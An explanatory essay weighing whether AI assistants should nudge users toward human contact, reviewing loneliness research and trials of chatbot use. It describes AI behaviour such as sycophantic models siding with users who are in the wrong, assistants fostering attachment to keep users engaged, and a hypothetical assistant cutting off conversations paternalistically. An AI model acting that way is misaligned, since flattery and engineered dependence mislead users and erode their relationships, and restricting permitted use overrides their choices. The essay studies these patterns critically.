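# Should AI assistants encourage human relationships or stay neutral about how people live?

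## The question and the terms it uses

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use mostly for tasks and information. Many people also talk to them about their private lives. Others use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which are marketed as a friend, partner or confidant. All these systems are available at any hour and will discuss a subject for as long as the user wants, so they may affect how much time people spend with one another and whom they turn to when something goes wrong. Developers can build an assistant that encourages users toward human relationships, or one that helps with whatever users bring without trying to influence their social lives. The dispute is mainly about the default, meaning what the assistant does without instructions either way. Hardly anyone thinks it should refuse a user who asks for help making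 friends.

An invented case makes the choice concrete. Martin, an adult who works from home, talks to an assistant most evenings about his job, the news and whatever he is reading. One evening he writes, "I've stopped answering my friends, and I feel better for it." He has not asked for advice or given a reason, and nothing else he has written suggests that he is in danger. The assistant could reply in at least six ways, which run from drawing him closer to the AI to pushing him hardest toward other people:

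1. Deepen the bond: it writes that it is glad to be the one he talks to, and that it will always be there.
2. Answer without comment: it acknowledges the remark and carries on with the evening's subject.
3. Ask what he wants: it asks whether this is a rest from his friends or a change he would like to last.
4. Give information: it mentions that long isolation can harm health, even in people who do not feel lonely.
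5. Suggest contacting a friend: it proposes that he write to one person he misses, and offers to help with the message.
6. Limit use: it cuts the evening conversations short until he has been in touch with somebody.

Much of the argument depends on which of these replies are neutral, which are nudges and which are paternalistic. A reply is neutral if it does not favour one view of how to live over another. A nudge is a way of presenting choices that makes people more likely to choose one, without forbidding the others or making them difficult or expensive. Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person without their consent, for their own good.

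Answering Martin without comment is arguably the most neutral response, and asking him what he wants is close to neutral. But if the assistant carries on as usual, he may think it approves, and a question about his friends turns his attention to them when he might have preferred to talk about his book. It is harder to say whether giving him information is neutral. Accurate facts leave the decision to him, but the assistant has to choose which facts to include. It nudges him if it mentions the health risks of isolation but leaves out that some people like being alone.

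Suggesting that Martin contact a friend is a nudge. It is also mildly paternalistic if the aim is his own good and he never agreed to be steered, so a reply can be both. Limiting his use is not a nudge, because it makes one option harder to choose, and it is the clearest case of paternalism among the six. Deepening the bond is also a nudge, but in the opposite direction. It is not paternalistic if a developer does it to keep Martin on the product, because the developer is not acting for his good.

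### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

The right reply depends partly on what has happened to Martin, and his one sentence could describe several quite different conditions. Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants. Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, whether or not one minds. People often experience one without the other. The plain-language summary of *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), a report by a World Health Organization commission, explains that people can feel lonely when surrounded by others, and can be isolated without feeling lonely, since some like being alone. Chosen solitude is social isolation that a person likes. By his own account, Martin is becoming isolated but is not lonely.

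That does not settle whether he is better off. WHO adds that isolation can still harm physical and mental health, especially over time. But it also treats the quality of relationships as part of social connection, along with their number and the support they provide, and it counts strained or negative relationships as a form of disconnection. Dropping his friends may have been an improvement for Martin if they belittled him, but if he is sliding into depression, the relief he reports may come from avoiding effort. The assistant has only one sentence to go on and cannot tell which is true.

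Even the definition of isolation contains a judgement. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the news release for the same report, defines it as "the objective lack of sufficient social connections". A researcher can count Martin's contacts objectively enough, but has to judge how many are sufficient, which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

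Researchers measure loneliness by questionnaire, commonly with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the eight-item form that UCLA provides, people mark how often each statement describes them, from never (one point) to often (four points). The statements include "I lack companionship", "There is no one I can turn to" and "People are around me but not with me". Two items, "I am an outgoing person" and "I can find companionship when I want it", count in reverse, so "never" earns four points. The score is the average of all eight items. The first question in a longer version, ARIC's *UCLA Loneliness Scale*, is how often the person feels "in tune" with the people around them.

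Large surveys need a shorter measure. ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office, recommends a three-item version for adults, which asks how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, plus one direct question about how often they feel lonely. Under the scoring in Georgetown University's *Loneliness*, each of the three answers earns one point for "hardly ever", two for "some of the time" or three for "often". Totals run from 3 to 9, and researchers have often classed people who score 6 or more as lonely.

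Suppose Martin answers "often" to the question about feeling isolated and "hardly ever" to the other two. He scores 5 and counts as not lonely. That is reasonable for a measure of distress, but it makes a low loneliness score poor evidence of human contact. The question about companionship also doesn't specify that the companion must be human. A user who regards a chatbot as company can truthfully answer "hardly ever", which lowers the score even if nobody has called or visited. A study of AI and loneliness is therefore much more informative if it also measures the time people spend with other people.

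WHO estimates that one in six people worldwide is lonely. The rate is 17 to 21% among people aged 13 to 29, with teenagers at the top of that range. It is about 24% in low-income countries and about 11% in high-income ones. There is less data on isolation, but it may affect up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents. WHO links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year.

The estimate of one in six uses data from 2014 to 2023, and the estimate of deaths uses data from 2014 to 2019. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so these figures mostly describe life before such assistants and cannot show their effects. WHO acknowledges that experts disagree about whether loneliness is rising. Loneliness and illness can also cause each other, and WHO lists poor health among both the main causes of loneliness and its effects.

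### How many people use AI for personal matters

Assistants and companion apps are marketed as different products, but people use them in overlapping ways. Replika's users can design an avatar, name it and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, while OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool for tasks. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of each product and interviewed 30 people, sampling only people who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. As expected, people used ChatGPT more for practical purposes and Replika more for emotional ones, but they also confided in ChatGPT and had Replika help with their writing. Users of both products liked the constant availability and endless tolerance. Because the sample included only heavy users, the study shows that the uses overlap but cannot show how often. Martin, who uses an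 assistant for company, is an example of this overlap.

Such use is small by volume. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Chatterji and colleagues of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues also collected conversations from regular ChatGPT users they had recruited, and 3.2% of those were on such topics. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a figure of 2.9% for Claude, from a starting pool of about 4.5 million conversations. Most of that was advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together came to less than 0.5%, although longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship that the user had not originally sought.

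Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of Claude conversations in the spring of 2026 sought personal guidance. That category includes careers, money and health, so this doesn't show that emotional use has doubled since the earlier figure. Relationships accounted for 12% of these conversations, which is less than 1% of all conversations.

Surveys of people give a different impression from counts of messages. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One adult in ten uses them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five uses them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say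 they get emotional support*, 2026).

British figures are higher, probably in part because the researchers asked about a broader range of uses. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular users use these systems for personal and emotional support.

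The two kinds of figure are compatible. Someone who sends two hundred messages about spreadsheets and three about a divorce barely affects the share of messages that seek support, but a survey would still count them as a person who sought it. More than one billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even a habit that only one user in a hundred has would involve more than ten million people.

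### How to read a trial

Gottfried and colleagues report that Americans most commonly say chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships. They may be right, but it is hard for anyone to know how their relationships would have gone without the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because lonely people may be more likely to start using chatbots. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to treatments by chance. The groups then start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause.

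Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it were ten points on a questionnaire, an effect of 0.10 would be one point. That effect would move a person from the middle of the scores to a point where about 54% of people are lonelier. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so this one is very small for an individual, though it could add up across a large population. A few people may also have changed a great deal even though the average change was small. The p-value was 0.028, which means that if giving up AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about three times in a hundred.

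Everyone in this trial had been willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, an offer many devoted users might refuse. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who left.

### The two positions

People who want assistants to encourage human contact point to the harm that isolation can do, often slowly and without the isolated person noticing. They argue that an assistant in daily use affects its users' social lives whatever its developer intends, so it may as well affect them for the better. If Martin told a good friend what he told the assistant, the friend would probably say something, and Martin can easily ignore a suggestion. People who want neutrality answer that Martin is an adult who knows his own friends, which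 the assistant does not, and that some people live well with very little company. They also object to the scale, because a friend who speaks up is one of many influences on Martin, whereas a developer that sets a default promotes the same idea of a good life to millions of strangers. They think the assistant should help Martin with what he decides, including reconnecting with his friends if he asks. Neither side supports deepening his bond with the assistant to keep him talking.

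## How everyday use of assistants changes contact with other people

Displacement occurs when AI use replaces contact with people, whether or not the user intends it. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot instead of a friend is an obvious example, but most people use assistants for work and information, and that can change their social lives too. If an assistant helps Martin, the home worker who has stopped answering his friends, finish a report at four instead of six, he has two free hours in which he could see somebody. Saving time is the most likely way for ordinary use to increase contact, though he might just as easily spend those hours reading.

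People also ask assistants questions they used to ask each other. Martin might once have rung a colleague about a spreadsheet, and the colleague would probably have asked how he was. Now he gets his answer faster from an assistant but misses the conversation. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that found even minimal everyday interactions make people happier and give them a sense of belonging.

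The same tasks can also lead to emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. If the reply is warm, the worker may take the next complaint to the assistant too and confide less in a friend. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones. People also ask assistants about their quarrels, and the advice can make them more or less willing to reconcile.

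Some of these effects would give people more company and others less. It takes experiments to find out which way the balance falls.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a trial in which Zhao and colleagues had 625 people who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day give up AI for either one day or fourteen. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth said they had never used it for social purposes, so most of what they gave up was help with tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages. Participants answered five surveys and, on most days, reported whom they had seen and how they had spent their time.

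The table shows the difference between the two groups in how much each outcome changed. A positive number means the outcome rose more, or fell less, among people who gave up AI for fourteen days.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
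| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

In the daily reports, the gaps in interactions and in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, as one would expect if people need time to find other ways of doing things. People without AI became slightly less lonely, but the researchers found no significant change in mood or general psychological well-being.

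People who lost their assistant worked about as long as before and socialised more. If assistants had been freeing up time for friends, these people should have worked longer and socialised less, so the trial shows no sign of that effect. They may have got less done in their working hours, since the trial measured time and not output.

Participants who gave up AI for two weeks also described in their own words how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described little or no change, nearly as many described an improvement, and 9% described worse or mixed results. In 8% of answers, people said they had turned to others for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others brainstormed with colleagues. Another 9% of answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because of less time on a device. This suggests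 that an assistant can take up spare time as well as save it.

### Whether contact explains the fall in loneliness

Zhao and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the extra contact was why people felt less lonely. They estimated how much giving up AI had changed socialising after one week, and how strongly socialising at that point predicted loneliness at the end, adjusting for people's starting levels. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the change in loneliness that may have come from socialising.

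The indirect effect through time spent socialising was a fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and the one through satisfaction with social contact was a fall of 0.054. These are about a quarter and about half of the overall effect of 0.10. They can't be added together, because they come from separate models and people who enjoy company more probably also spend more time in it. Both estimates are imprecise, and the interval for time spent socialising only just excludes zero.

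A deeper problem is that the researchers randomised AI use but could not randomise socialising. Someone who had a good first week might have gone out more and also felt less lonely a week later, without the socialising causing the drop in loneliness. Zhao and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Its results are consistent with people feeling less lonely because they saw more of each other, but do not prove that this was the reason.

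In the trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of AI use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. Someone who has taken every question to an assistant for three years, for example, may no longer think of asking colleagues. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

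The finding about minutes fits poorly with the simplest account of displacement, in which an hour with AI is an hour taken from other people. If that were so, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Perhaps which habits AI has replaced matters more than how long people spend with it. But participants estimated their own minutes, and poor estimates could hide a real link between time spent with AI and the gain from stopping.

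### How much weight the trial can bear

Participants knew they were giving up AI for two weeks. Those who expected the break to make them more sociable may have made more effort to see people, or recalled more contact in the surveys than they actually had. The researchers had the comparison group give up AI for one day partly to reduce this problem, but one day is plainly different from two weeks. The bonuses also differed, at $5.71 for the day and $80 for the two weeks.

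The results may not hold for people who would have refused the $40 a week. Some of them may depend on AI for company, and taking it away could do them more good or more harm. About 19% of those who finished the two weeks used AI during that time, so the measured effect is probably smaller than the effect of complete abstinence.

The size of the effect on loneliness is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about 0.1, but they recruited only enough people to detect one of 0.3. The p-value they report implies a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate.

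Two weeks after the trial ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The increase from 0.10 is well within the margin of error, so it does not show that the benefit grew. Only 442 people answered this last survey, about 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the one-day group, and people who thought the break had helped them may have been more likely to reply. The fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

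A break from AI also differs from never having had it, because people who lose a tool for two weeks know they will get it back and can put off the work that needs it most. Still, the trial studied the assistants people were using in the summer of 2026, and it measured contact with people as well as loneliness. OpenAI funded the participants' pay but had no part in the design or analysis.

### A month of daily conversations

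*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks, for about five minutes at a time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of subject. They then compared the nine groups on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

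The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported some effects of voice and topic, but in the revised version they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. They found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, since nobody was told to use it more, and people who were already lonely may have talked for longer.

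No group in this trial went without AI. If five minutes a day had made everyone slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, the change would have appeared in all nine groups and comparing them would not have revealed it. The trial is therefore evidence about whether voice and topic matter, but not about whether talking to an assistant every day is better or worse than not doing so. It does not contradict the result of taking AI away.

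At the start and end of the month, the same participants also said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with another person or with an AI. Shi and colleagues report that among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topic, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal topics.

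The figures of 10.3% and 11.6% are almost certainly percentage points rather than proportions of the starting share. If a quarter of people favour AI at the start, a rise of 11.6 percentage points brings the share to about 37%, whereas a rise of 11.6% of the original share brings it only to about 28%. A later paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives shares that appear to cover all the groups together. Preference for AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% and preference for humans fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, changes of 6.5 and 5.6 percentage points. These are close to the averages of the earlier figures, 7.0 and 5.2, if the three topic groups were about the same size and the non-personal one did not change. As a proportion of its starting level, preference for AI rose by about 26%, which is far from the 7.0 average.

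More than three quarters of people still favoured a human at the end of the month. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have been open to both a human and AI, and coming to like talking to AI need not mean liking talking to friends any less.

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, personal conversation probably caused the shift in stated preferences. But in the same 981 people, Fang and colleagues detected no effect of topic on loneliness or socialising. Perhaps people's habits change later than their preferences, and four weeks was too short to see it. Or people who say they would talk to an AI may go on talking to their friends as before.

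Shi and colleagues also ran experiments on how a single conversation changes whether people prefer to talk to an AI or a person. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said which they would rather discuss it with. They expected humans to be more supportive but also more judgmental. The researchers then randomly assigned them to message one or the other for five minutes, so many did not get the partner they had chosen. People rated AI support as better only if they had chosen AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose AI in the future, even if they had asked for a human.

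That matters for people who turn to an assistant at midnight because their friends are asleep, since they may find it a poor substitute and still be more likely to use it next time. However, the human partners in these experiments were strangers recruited for the study. A stranger who types for five minutes is easier to replace than an old friend, so the results apply more to first conversations than to established friendships.

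### Advice about quarrels

An assistant gets only one side of a quarrel, and many models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all of these posts, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

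They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people talked to a flattering or a critical chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Afterwards, participants rated how willing they were to apologise, try to improve matters or change their behaviour.

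Flattering replies made people 28% and 21% less willing to repair the imagined disputes, and 10% less willing to repair the real ones. The 10% drop, about half a point on a seven-point scale, is the best guide to ordinary use because those quarrels had actually happened. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism.

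These experiments measured intentions, not whether participants later apologised. Making up is also not always the right outcome, particularly for someone leaving a friend who treats them badly. But flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. That is a fault even when the user is right, because people who ask for advice on a quarrel usually need to hear how the other person sees it.

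Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. Telling them that a human, not an AI, had written a reply did not change its influence on their judgment. A flattering friend might therefore do the same damage, but an assistant is available after every argument, and the models in this study sided with the user much more readily than people did.

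The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the 10% may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than from flattery making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval, as Martin might if the assistant didn't challenge his remark.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares flattery with a neutral alternative, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In the main trial, most of the 1,364 participants spent three weeks discussing personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while the rest had no assigned conversations with AI. The researchers picked situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help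 someone, because flattery can do the most damage there.

By the end, people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough. Those feelings could plausibly lead someone to put off calling a friend.

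Over the three weeks, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between the flattering and neutral groups in time spent with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had a neutral one. This result makes it more likely that criticism accounts for some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. Both teams relied at least partly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may flatter more or less.

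### What the trials show about displacement

Only the trial by Zhao and colleagues found a change in how much people saw of each other. It is also the only one whose main comparison was between using AI and not using it. The others mostly compared one kind of AI conversation with another, so they could have missed a loss of contact caused by every kind, and their results are not evidence against displacement. Still, the evidence that AI use displaces actual contact comes from one trial with a small effect, which other researchers should repeat.

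The evidence on support and quarrels is about what people want and feel. After a few weeks of personal or flattering conversations with AI, people were more willing to confide in it, and flattery left them a little less content with the company they had. Researchers did not detect any withdrawal from other people. Whether people would withdraw after a year is unknown, but the worry is reasonable because friendships depend partly on people sharing their troubles with each other. Companion apps, which people use specifically for company, may have different effects.

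People saw more of each other when they gave up an assistant they had used mostly for tasks, and this finding complicates the choice of a default more than any other. An assistant that never comments on how Martin lives may still reduce his contact with other people by answering questions he would have asked a colleague. Encouraging him to write to a friend when he mentions his friends would not change this, because the assistant would be responding to one remark on one evening, while he has questions for it all day.

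## Whether AI companions reduce loneliness, and for whom

Companies sell companion apps partly as a remedy for loneliness. People do tend to feel less lonely after fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot, but most trials so far suggest that they are no less lonely a month later. The results look more contradictory than they are because researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared chatbots with different alternatives.

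### Relief within minutes

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, online workers spent fifteen minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot but believed it was a person. Before and after, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale, each scored from 0 to 100.

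| How people spent fifteen minutes | Loneliness before | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a stranger | 38.4 | −7.1 | Yes |
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | −6.8 | Yes |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | −9.9 | Yes |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | −3.1 | No |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | +4.9 | Yes |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as the stranger did. Doing nothing made people lonelier, unsurprisingly, since the researchers had told them to avoid devices, people and pets. The groups had 32 to 58 people each and started at quite different levels of loneliness, so small differences between them mean little. In a later experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, so that participants could not adjust a second answer to fit the first. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had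 talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used a chatbot that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar.

The researchers also tested why the conversations help. They gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. One was instructed to be caring and friendly, another gave formal help without emotion, and the third handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring chatbot and 2.1 with the formal one, and did not change significantly with the third. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the caring chatbot and 25 with the formal one. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference in loneliness reduction between the two.

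However, the researchers could not randomise the feeling of being heard, and someone who had enjoyed the conversation may have given more positive answers to every question. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for ordinary assistants as well as companion apps, because today's assistants are much warmer than the formal chatbot in this experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found a clear rise in what it calls relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. An assistant that replies warmly to Martin's complaints about work can probably give him much the same relief as a companion app.

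The relief from loneliness seems to wear off between conversations. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 314 people chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a chat. But before their daily chat, companion users had an average score of 36.6, about the same as the group without a chatbot, which scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, which suggests that the chatbot did not cause the decline.

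In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) accepts this reading and describes the relief as acute rather than durable. Even temporary relief may be worth having, as with a pill that eases back pain for an evening, provided it does not make the underlying problem worse.

### Two to four weeks

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students to test whether the relief from talking to a companion every day adds up to a lasting drop in loneliness. Every day for two weeks, students in one group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, those in another chatted with a bot named Sam, and those in a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to behave like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Students completed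 the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15.

Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam did no better than the one-sentence journal. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, which mostly measured loneliness right after the conversation. A chatbot could comfort students every evening without making them less lonely by the end of the fortnight.

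Li suggests that reciprocity explains the difference, because people who talk to a chatbot "never have the chance to give something back". There are other possible explanations. De Freitas points out that the students in the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Two first-years who text every day may also have lunch together and meet each other's friends. The comparison should include that possibility because it is part of what a human stranger offers, but a chatbot with no memory would be a poor stand-in for the products people actually use.

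Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the commercial chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few participants, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.10 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues found. The result therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

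Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their interactions with family and friends. Participants rated this impact on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the midpoint. Someone who thought Replika had helped a great deal would therefore get the same score as someone who thought it had done great damage. The finding suggests that people who see a chatbot as more humanlike feel more affected by it, for better or worse.

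De Freitas describes a trial of this length, six weeks, that did find a benefit. Students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. A companion designed to improve well-being may work better than Sam or Replika. But the control students had no daily task, so some of the gain could have come from simply taking part in a programme. A control group that kept a journal might have shown whether it did.

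The largest trial had the least favourable results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The people who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and lower in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

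This result is strong evidence because it is consistent with the opposite experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues took AI away and people became slightly less lonely and saw more of each other. The trials involved different countries and different kinds of use, so a quirk in one trial's design is unlikely to explain both results. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, which would make a person less inclined to call someone or go out.

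However, the French participants talked about personal matters because researchers had asked them to, and people do this far less when they can choose the subject. In the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier, Shi and colleagues classified 43% of conversations as emotional support among people assigned personal topics, but only about 10% among people who could choose their own. Choice also mattered in Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, so someone who occasionally confides in a chatbot when they feel like it may fare better than the French participants did.

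### Wanting it more while liking it less

People usually want what they enjoy, but they can keep wanting something long after they stop enjoying it much, as a smoker may with cigarettes. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with AI that seeks a relationship. They distinguished liking, or how pleasant or engaging people find an experience, from wanting, the desire to continue it or seek it out again.

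The researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they produced five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm and sociable, so they could test how the effects changed with the amount of warmth. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed politics.

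In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the cold ones. Attachment grew over the same month, however. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and their sadness was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster. People who used those versions also became more likely to intend to seek AI companionship in future. The sense of being understood by the AI declined in every group, and faster with the warmer versions.

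The comparison with addiction has limits. These are shifts of a few points, people still liked the warm versions slightly better at the end, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some sadness at the end of a daily routine is normal. But Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use when they compared these participants with 1,506 others who had only one conversation with the AI during the month. That makes the pattern worrying, because people usually get some benefit from the good friends they grow attached to.

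Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already warmer than neutral. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions to short conversations. If the appeal of warmth fades over twenty sessions, a rating taken after one session will overstate how much people will value warmth later.

The subject of conversation also affected reliance, which Kirk and colleagues measured by asking, among other things, whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who had emotional conversations than among those who talked about politics, but only 2.7 points higher with warm versions than with cold ones. Making an assistant less warm would therefore remove only part of its appeal to someone who talks to it about their problems.

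### A year of surveys

Longer-term evidence comes from following people who choose for themselves whether to use a companion, because nobody has assigned people to use or avoid one for a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. They tested whether changes in social chatbot use predicted later changes in loneliness, and the reverse.

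The results differed by measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use tended to feel lonelier at a later survey, and people who felt lonelier tended to increase their use. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small and similar in size, and cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral.

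Following the same people over time is better than comparing users with non-users once, because it shows which change came first and reduces the influence of lasting differences such as shyness. But a third event can still cause both changes. Suppose a woman divorces in April, starts talking to a chatbot in May while her friends are giving her extra support, and feels loneliest in August, after that support has faded. Her chatbot use would predict her later loneliness, although the divorce caused both. Statistical adjustment helps only with events that researchers thought to ask about. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory, so the findings need to be tested again before anyone relies on them.

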